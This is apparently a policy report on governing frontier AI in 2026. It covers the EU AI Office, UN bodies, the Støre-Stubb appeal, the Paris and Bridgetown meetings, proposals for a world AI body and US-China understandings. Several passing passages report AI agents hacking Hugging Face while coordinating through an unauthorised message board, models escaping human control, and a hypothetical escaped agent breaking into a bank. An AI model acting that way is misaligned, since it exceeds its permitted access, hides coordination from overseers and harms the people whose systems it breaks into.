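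The Office is also understaffed. Only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in spring 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, some from the United States, Britain and China. If a majority of the panel warns of a systemic risk, the Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

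### How Europe got access to Mythos

The EU negotiated access to one of the most restricted American models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, but for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, rather than the AI Office. ENISA began testing the model in September, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the talks took five months and that ENISA is also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ENISA advises the Commission department that houses the AI Office, so its findings may be useful there, but its tests are not a formal evaluation under the Act.

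It is unclear whether the Office could have compelled Anthropic to provide the model. The Act covers models on the EU market. Mythos 5 was not on general sale, but its public version, Fable 5, was, so the Commission could argue that the underlying model was already on the market.

### What the member states kept

The Act leaves national security to the member states. It also excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. Because this covers only exclusive use, a company that sells a model to French banks must follow the rules for that model even if the French army uses it too. But the Office has no authority over a system that only the army uses, much as Euratom's inspectors had none over French bomb material.

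Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* gives the official reasons for excluding national security from the AI Act, including the EU treaty's rule that national security is each state's responsibility. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a blog post from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, argues that the exclusion contradicts earlier EU case law, and that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security. A future ruling could narrow the exclusion. For now, a government can build and use an AI system for hacking without telling the Office.

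Governments also kept control of their AI industries and most of their computing capacity. The Office cannot allocate chips or tell a government which data centres to build, and national authorities still license exports, as the Dutch government does for ASML's machines. The EU does support joint projects. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy* announced competitions to develop frontier models and better access to "AI factories", shared computing centres for AI. These projects offer money and computing time, and governments and companies can take part without giving the Office control over what they already have.

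In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for AI models themselves and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had the developer Mistral to protect, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. The three governments later gave way, and all 27 EU governments endorsed the final text of the AI Act in February 2024.

### Keeping a model out and getting one in

A hospital in Kraków can use an American model only if the developer offers it, the US government permits the sale and the AI Office does not block it. The Office can therefore block access but cannot grant it. The AI Act does not require anyone to sell to Europeans, so a developer can leave the EU market without violating it.

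The Office has influence over companies because they want to sell to about 450 million Europeans. It has much less influence over a government that has already decided to give up those sales. In June the US government was willing to stop all foreign sales of Anthropic's two newest models, so a European threat to block some of them would have achieved nothing.

European rules can even reduce access to models. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Its main concern was privacy law rather than the AI Act, but a developer could also withhold a model because of the Act, without any decision by the AI Office.

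The American and European powers could also conflict directly. If the Office demanded access to a model while an American order barred all foreigners from using it, the developer would have to break one law or the other. This did not happen in 2026 because the American order ended a month before the Office's powers began. Breaking American export law can lead to prison, so a company would probably obey the American order and contest any European fine in court.

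### American objections

The Trump administration has attacked European technology rules since it took office. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. That August, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he thought discriminated against American companies. He did not mention the AI Act, but Europe cannot replace the chips he threatened to restrict. Meta objected to the code of practice, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

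The Commission replied to Trump that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate business on its own territory. It has maintained that its digital rules apply equally to companies from all countries. The AI Act falls mainly on American companies because they make most of the leading models, but Mistral and Chinese developers face the same threshold. Unlike the American order against Anthropic, the Act has published criteria. It also provides a right to go to court.

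European companies complained too. In July 2025 more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, then four months later proposed delaying the high-risk rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the official reason for the delay, which is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. American pressure may have contributed, but the rules for frontier models still took effect on time.

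### A precedent or a product of the single market?

The EU adopted the AI Act mainly under its power to keep trade flowing between member states. If each government had written its own AI rules, a developer might have needed 27 versions of a product. A single law avoided that, and the Commission and the Court were already in place to enforce it. Governments could approve it by qualified majority, which normally means at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A world body would have no comparable trade power, enforcement institutions or majority voting rule to build on.

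The member states also gave up little. Most have no frontier developer, so they were delegating power over foreign companies that they could hardly have controlled alone. Kenya and its neighbours could similarly set joint conditions for selling AI in East Africa, but a developer would lose less by leaving their smaller market. Both arrangements involve countries jointly controlling AI imports, whereas the United States and China would have to give up control over their AI exports.

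Some of the Office's methods could still spread without a single market. A global inspectorate could copy its incident reports and its rules for outside testing, and Christoph suggests that regulators elsewhere could build on its findings. But testers would need permission from developers' home governments, as Britain's testers found in September.

The French company Mistral will be a better test than any American company of how much power the member states have delegated. If the Office ever tells Mistral to withdraw its best model, the French government will have to decide whether to let a body in Brussels overrule it on a technology it considers essential. In a similar case, France stopped following Euratom's supply rules after 1964, when they no longer suited its nuclear industry.

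## The United Nations and the proposals for an international AI body

No worldwide body has powers like those of the EU AI Office. The United Nations has a panel of scientists that reports on AI and a yearly meeting where governments discuss it. In autumn 2026 more than twenty governments asked for something stronger, but they did not propose that an international body decide who may use a frontier model. Some researchers have designed bodies that would do this. The United States rejects any global governance of AI.

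### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's AI panel and dialogue both originated with a group of advisers whom Guterres appointed in 2023. A year later the group proposed, among other things, an exchange for technical standards and a small AI office, according to the United Nations. It also considered an agency that could monitor and enforce rules, but thought it too early to recommend one. Governments agreed to set up the panel and the dialogue in September 2024, and the General Assembly settled the terms for both in August 2025 without a vote.

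The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They write a yearly report that may inform policy but may not prescribe it. Guterres presented the candidates, who came from every region, in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate argued that the UN was exceeding its mandate, although the panel can only advise, which is the weakest power an international body can have.

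The panel's co-chairs, Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, presented a preliminary report on 1 July (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). According to the United Nations, the panel warned that AI might do catastrophic damage, either by itself or through human misuse.

The panel also publishes shorter briefs, including one in September on the OpenAI agents that had hacked the platform Hugging Face. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it described how the agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The brief was useful to governments without testers of their own. But unlike the EU AI Office, the panel cannot demand a model or a document from a developer.

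The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the United Nations, Guterres told delegates that the panel would provide the evidence and that the Dialogue must "give the world direction". The Dialogue makes no binding decisions, so it can give direction only when governments already agree.

The Dialogue has brought in countries that other forums left out. Guterres said that 111 of those taking part had never joined any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He presumably meant discussions outside the UN, since the whole General Assembly had adopted a resolution on AI in March 2024. Interest in AI has also grown within the Assembly. New York University's Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of 194 speeches in the 2026 debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022.

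### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, the day before that debate opened, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a one-page appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026). The appeal asks companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. It also asks governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted testing.

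The third request, the one about a new body, is that UN members "build on existing international mechanisms" and "explore creating an international institution" that would be "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

On the ladder of powers, this body would set standards and perhaps inspect. "Enable verification" is weaker than "verify", because the institution might only supply methods and leave the checking to governments. The power to convene meetings is new to AI, but it would not let the institution make decisions. If the institution had existed in April 2026, Anthropic's announcement of Mythos might have triggered a meeting. Governments could have compared what they knew and urged Anthropic to share the model with hospitals abroad, but the company and the US government would still have chosen who got it.

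The institution would also have to find out that a model had crossed a threshold. Unless it tested models itself, it would depend on the developer or the developer's home government to report the result. A government that wanted to keep a new capability secret would have a strong reason not to report it.

The first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026) gives the same count of leaders and countries. A 21st country had joined by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan were not among the original signatories. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on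 AI* (Hallas, 2026) notes the American absence and compares the idea to Anthropic's earlier proposal for a global body.

Critics in Norway called the appeal toothless, and Morten Goodwin, a professor quoted in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026), said it had no real power. That is true of any appeal, and this one was meant to lead to an institution. A more serious weakness is that neither of the two countries with frontier developers signed it. The signatories could found an institution without them, but it would have no leading developers to inspect.

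### Paris and Bridgetown

Macron gathered governments and companies in Paris on 9 November. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. They include Britain, France and Japan, which were not among the first signatories of the September appeal, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers were not on the list. By 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

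The governments and companies agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They did not propose a new institution. Developers promised to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities" and to do so under those authorities' oversight. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incident reports would help.

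Developers also promised to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. EU law may not cover training and internal use, and OpenAI and Anthropic could make that argument about their incidents in the summer. The promise does cover them, but nobody can enforce it. The commitment to support independent evaluation applies "where appropriate" and "consistent with existing practices", so a developer can keep choosing its own testers. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

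Two weeks later, Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. It drew more than 250 people from governments, companies, research and civil society, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that cannot afford to do this alone.

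| Meeting in 2026 | Most ambitious request | Who would hold the power |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 21 September | An institution that sets standards, enables verification and convenes states | A new international body, if UN members create one |
| Paris, 9 November | A common framework for testing, and shared incident reports | National authorities and developers |
| Bridgetown, 23 November | A worldwide risk framework with independent oversight, within a year | Still to be negotiated |

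A year is very little time to agree on a treaty. Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and an international conference adopted its Statute almost three years later, with both superpowers taking part. The General Assembly could adopt a framework as a resolution by next November, but the resolution would not be binding. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline.

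In a video message to Bridgetown, Macron went further than the text he had sponsored, arguing that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they can sell in a country's market. This would give the principles some force, but only in markets that developers are unwilling to lose. The EU already sets such conditions on market access, and one of the blueprints for a world body would apply them to whole countries.

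### The American refusal

American officials have repeatedly rejected a global AI authority in similar terms. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a UN meeting in September 2025 that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to take "centralized control" of AI, according to Axios (2025). That autumn, the United States told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that attempts to control AI through the UN were "counterproductive" and that AI governance must respect national sovereignty.

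The US position did not soften in 2026. Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In June, Jacob Helberg of the State Department said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026), though he was open to working with allies on particular security threats. In September, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

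In New Delhi, Kratsios argued that each country should regulate AI according to its own needs, and that rules based on speculative risks protect established companies and hold back developing countries. He also warned that centralised control in the name of safety could make tyranny easier. This warning is a serious objection to any body that would own the leading models, because such a body would be hard to restrain, but it applies much less to a body that publishes test results.

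He also told the delegates in New Delhi that international efforts are either "purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". This describes the UN bodies' dilemma fairly well. The panel has wide support partly because it has no power over anyone, while a body with power over access would require the United States to give up some self-determination. But inspection is a middle option, and the United States has accepted it for chemical plants and some civilian nuclear sites.

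Kratsios offered other countries American technology as a way to be independent. "They build it; it's yours," he said of AI infrastructure built by American companies. Four months later, in June, his government barred every foreign national from using two American models. A country that owned its data centre would have kept it and any open models running there, but would have lost Fable 5 like everyone else. Kratsios opposes central control by an international body, but the order showed that the US government already has a good deal of central control itself.

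*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts President Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. On international authority, however, the United States is not alone. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the Security Council meeting on 23 September, Russia's delegate said that states should decide on controls at the national level. The United States and Russia could each veto any attempt to create an international AI body through the Council. France, which chaired the meeting, wanted common rules within the UN and a global governance mechanism.

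American developers are more open to international checks than their government. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Council for common standards and a fast system for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed systems that would let states evaluate frontier models, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Neither man's proposals would stop a company from choosing its customers, so neither was offering to give up much.

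Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Bengio went further and called for frontier AI to be licensed. If national regulators issued the licences, the power to decide on access would stay with the US and Chinese governments. An international licensing body would be the first international body to decide on access to AI, and it would need the consent of the government that has most firmly refused.

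### China's proposed organisation

In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, and China suggested basing the organization there. Li warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese experience and products with developing countries. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* points out that the US AI Action Plan, published three days earlier, called for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

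Chinese officials described the organisation's work as cooperation on innovation, development and governance. They did not suggest that it should inspect Chinese developers or decide who may use their models. China would therefore give up little by joining, while gaining influence over standards and closer relations with countries that buy its technology. A Kenyan ministry, for example, might get training or help running a Chinese open model, but it would not get a vote on whether a Chinese company publishes its next one.

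China also accepts the idea of international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). It is hard to tell how serious China is, because it can support UN oversight without having to submit to it as long as the United States blocks it. The Soviet Union accepted inspection in principle in 1946, when doing so made the Americans look unreasonable. A firm offer to let foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre would be better evidence of China's commitment.

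American officials are reasonably worried about an organisation based in Shanghai and shaped by China. But if the United States refuses to take part in UN work on AI, it will have less chance to resist Chinese proposals there.

### What poorer countries want

Many governments without frontier developers worry more about being left out than about a model escaping its makers' control. At Bridgetown, delegates asked governments, businesses and philanthropists to give every country a basic level of computing power through regional pools of AI chips. They also called for more investment in training and institutions in developing countries. The UN has similar plans. More than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-backed training network by July, and Guterres was preparing recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

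Guterres has set a target of $3 billion for the fund, which is small by the industry's standards. That would pay for roughly one frontier training cluster, shared by all the countries concerned. Those countries would get more from the cluster by running existing models on it than by trying to train a competitor to the American ones.

A regional pool of computing power in East Africa could let Kenyan hospitals run an open model on computers that no foreign developer can switch off, but they could not run Mythos there because Anthropic does not release its weights. The pool would also need chips, most of which come from American companies under American export rules. Sharing computing power would make poorer countries less dependent on foreign developers for ordinary work, but would help them least with the restricted models.

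Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed with an interviewer that a frontier developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the developer's models in an emergency. She said the right to stop using a model "has to be a condition of the sale".

Her switch would protect Barbados from a dangerous model but not from losing a useful one. A small country would also find it hard to insist on one. The European Commission can threaten to remove a model from a market of 450 million people, but a developer could leave Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000, and lose little. Developers would find it harder to refuse a clause that many small countries adopted together. An international body could write such a clause without holding any power over access itself.

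In November, the UN panel recommended that smaller countries test models in their own languages, because many models perform worse and can be less safe in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A Kenyan institute, for example, could probably find faults in Swahili that American testers would miss. Smaller countries can do this testing on their own, using publicly available models, without requesting early access.

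### Four blueprints

Researchers had drawn up plans for stronger institutions well before the diplomats met. Four of these plans show the range of powers an AI body might have and how each plan would affect the Kenyan hospitals described in the first section.

**Certifying countries.** *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Governments would agree on minimum standards for civilian AI, and the organisation would certify each country that had adequate laws and a regulator able to enforce them. Certified countries would then refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop selling advanced chips to uncertified countries, and the organisation could make both bans a condition of certification.

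The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and the United States stops airlines from opening new American routes if their home country falls short of the organisation's standards. Under this method, national regulators would still issue licences, and the inspectors would need to see fewer company secrets than if they examined models themselves.

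Certification would put the most pressure on countries that need foreign markets. Kenya could hardly do without its certificate. But if the United States failed the test, its trading partners would have to ban American products that use AI, which now include much of what America sells, and they would be very reluctant to do that. Certification also would not entitle a country to buy frontier models. Even if Kenya passed every test, the US government could still refuse its hospitals a restricted model.

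**Distributing models.** *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) described four institutions, including a Frontier AI Collaborative. This partnership of governments and companies would develop or acquire advanced models and make them available to countries that would otherwise go without. The paper compared it to Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries.

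The Collaborative comes closest to what Kenya needs, since the hospitals could apply to it instead of to Washington. The paper describes two difficulties. Many countries lack the infrastructure and trained staff to use a model well, so access alone might not achieve much. The Collaborative would also have to spread useful technology without spreading dangerous capabilities, which is particularly hard with a model that can find security holes for both hospitals and criminals.

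A third difficulty is that suppliers might donate very little, as happened with the IAEA's pool of nuclear fuel. An American developer might donate an older model to the Collaborative for the publicity. To donate its newest model, it would need its government's consent, and under an order like the one in June, the Collaborative would count as a foreign user.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposed four connected institutions, most of them modelled on nuclear ones. National regulators would assess and approve the largest training runs. An International AI Agency would monitor the regulators. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar countries without certified rules from importing advanced chips. The United States and its allies would train frontier models in a joint project with companies.

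The plan relies on hardware because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge software, and few countries make the best chips. It resembles the rule that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group sell only to countries that accept IAEA safeguards. It would also share that rule's weaknesses, since smugglers have already taken several hundred thousand chips to China and Huawei makes its own.

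Belfield's plan would require the United States to give up less than the other proposals would. Other countries would have to accept inspection to get chips, and the joint project would keep the most advanced models in American and allied hands. A comparable bargain worked for nuclear power, partly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised countries without nuclear weapons help with civilian technology. To be equally attractive to Kenya, a chip agreement would have to promise some access to the models as well as the hardware.

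*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed giving a single international consortium a monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would ban all other advanced development, leave narrower AI to the market, and share the benefits of the consortium's work. Miotti later founded the campaign group ControlAI.

MAGIC follows much the same logic as the authority that the American consultants designed in 1946. If only one organisation may train frontier models, anyone else who trains one is breaking the rules, whatever their purpose. Data centres would still be harder to inspect than uranium mines, because inspectors would need to know what a data centre was computing.

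The proposal leaves aside whether governments would agree to it. Governments would face the problem that divided Baruch and Gromyko, since the United States would have to close its companies' frontier laboratories and trust that China was doing the same. A monopoly would also leave no independent developer to notice the consortium's mistakes. The consortium's members could give Kenyan hospitals access even if the US government objected, but they could also refuse, and Kenya would have no other supplier.

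| Blueprint | Main powers of the new bodies | What the United States would give up | What the Kenyan hospitals would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Set standards and certify countries, with trade bans by members | The freedom to regulate its developers as it likes | No right to a model |
| Ho and colleagues | Acquire or develop models and distribute them | Control over any model it let the Collaborative have | A possible second supplier |
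| Belfield | Monitor regulators and decide which countries qualify for chips | Some secrecy, and chip sales to countries that fail | Chips for Kenya if it qualifies, but no right to a model |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Own all frontier models and decide who uses them | Its independent frontier industry | Access if the members agree |

The two blueprints that could give the hospitals a restricted model depend most on the United States handing over its technology. The other two are more plausible because they do not require the United States to transfer it. The institution proposed in the Call for Control would be weaker than any of the four, since it could not withhold trade, chips or models from anyone.

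### One body or a network of institutes

Konstantinos Komaitis, a researcher on internet governance, argues for a network of national institutes instead of one central body. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union and Kenya, started such a network in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and China is not a member. The signatories of the Paris declaration want the network to help make test methods and results comparable across countries.

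Institutes can begin working together without a treaty. On 12 November, for example, Britain and Norway agreed to share good practice on testing and knowledge of what advanced AI can do. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the agreement "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law". Two ministers could therefore sign it without asking their parliaments to ratify it.

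National testers can also hold security clearances and study secret threats, which an international team with Russian and Chinese members could not easily do. With several national institutes, one may find a danger that another misses. A network of institutes also suits the American position better than any world authority would, because each government keeps the final decision. The United States has helped build the existing network while rejecting global governance.

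But a network has only the access its members have. When the White House asked developers in September to withhold new models from Britain's institute, no partner institute could overrule the request. A Norwegian tester who depends on British findings would have lost access too. Most poorer countries have no institute, so even with a network they have to trust richer countries' results.

A single international body would have a better claim to impartiality than a network of national institutes. Doubts about American inspectors were one reason the United States handed nuclear inspections to the IAEA, and AI testing has the same problem. The Chinese government is unlikely to accept a British report that an American model is safe, and the American government is unlikely to accept a Chinese report on a Chinese model. Adding more institutes from friendly countries to a network would not solve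 this.

One body would also save some work, because a developer could submit a model once instead of negotiating with ten governments, and countries without testers could use the same results as everyone else. But it would take years to set up, and members would fight over what it may investigate, as Russia's objections to the chemical weapons inspectors showed. If it had to decide by consensus, it might publish nothing about the most important models.

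The institutes in the network could first agree on how to measure a model's abilities, such as breaking into computers, and an international inspectorate could later use those methods. The IAEA took over American inspections in much the same way. For now the network is the more realistic choice for testing among allies, but it gives the American and Chinese governments no way to check each other.

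## The United States and China: agreements without an international body

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, and both governments published the terms. The evidence for the larger promises, on guardrails and military AI, is what American officials said about a meeting in Shenzhen in November. None of these understandings covers who may use a frontier model.

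### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese described them in similarly polite terms, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, describes the results as modest.

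In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, but they signed no treaty and set up no way to verify compliance. Each could still use AI elsewhere in its nuclear forces, for example to analyse warning data. A commentary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and recommends that the two sides agree on red lines instead.

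The Geneva channel lapsed after the change of American president (Asia Society, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*). The Trump administration showed little interest in reviving it until Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, which alarmed officials in both capitals (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue. Xiao finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without one (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

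### What the two governments published

Xi then paid a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results. The seventh sets up a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House published almost the same text but replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to use this term. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout and mentions no such agreement. The choice of term matters little, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution when only one government reports a promise.

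If an American company's AI agent escaped during testing and broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A prompt call through the channel could stop them from retaliating. But the US government would first have to learn of the escape from the company, and then be willing to admit it.

Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. In mid-November they had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The United States and the Soviet Union were at a similar stage in 1963, when they set up their hotline. In 1971 they also promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and lead to war. A similar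 AI agreement would have to specify, for example, whether a government must report a model that has escaped but not yet done any damage.

### What one side said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this agreement. It says the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relations in general, but on AI it reports only Xi's view that they should coordinate against safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation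 could hamper innovation.

The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a further agreement, on military AI. In the interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version of the agreement would cover a ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile, while the second probably would not. China's account of the meeting mentions neither version. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that the two governments have not explained how the agreement would work.

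| Understanding | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Published | Published |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Published | Published, in nearly the same words |
| Guardrails for AI, November 2026 | Reported after the meeting, without details | Only Xi's call for coordination and human control |
| Humans in military AI decisions, November 2026 | Bessent's description in an interview | Not in the official account of the meeting |

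China's government may still take the danger seriously. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

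Officials read *Qiushi* to learn which views the Party approves, so the essay makes it easier for Chinese negotiators to discuss loss of control, as the Center for American Progress (2026) had urged both governments to do before their September talks. But an article does not commit the government to anything, and warnings about AI also suit China diplomatically while the United States is rejecting global rules. Scott Singer, also of the Carnegie Endowment, told ThePrint that Chinese officials worry about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. Even if that worry is sincere, they could still resist limits on Chinese developers.

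### How the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other

Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union shows how much two rivals can do without an international body. Each side watched the other with satellites. They exchanged lists of their weapons, and each sent its own inspectors to verify the other's list. The two governments settled disputes in joint commissions, where neither could outvote the other.

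The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. For short-notice visits, inspectors named a site after arriving in the country, and the host had nine hours to take them there. Each side could make 185 such visits: 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Each could also station up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories.

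New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. Each could make 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the host could hide under covers to protect their design. The two sides carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic halted them in March 2020, nearly all that the treaty allowed in that time. They also exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about movements and other changes.

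Both treaties depended on the two governments continuing to cooperate. The INF inspections ended in 2001, although the ban remained. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations, and there was no third party to settle the dispute. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Russia refused to resume New START inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023.

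New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no binding limits on their nuclear arsenals (Averre, *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*, 2026). Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. In Shenzhen, he, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

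The AI understandings are much closer to the 1963 hotline than to either treaty. They set no limits, so there is nothing to inspect. A treaty on frontier models would also be harder to verify than the INF Treaty, because inspectors would have to work out what a data centre was being used for. The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so inspectors who found one did not have to work out its purpose.

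### Why two rivals may prefer to deal alone

A bilateral deal limits how many people learn a country's secrets. An international inspectorate would employ people from many countries, while the detailed data under New START went to only one other government. In an AI deal between the United States and China, however, each would reveal its secrets to the government most likely to use them. *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (Axios, 2026) reports that a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI. Covers can hide a warhead's design from inspectors, but a model has no equivalent. The United States might therefore prefer a neutral inspector to a Chinese one, if it accepted any.

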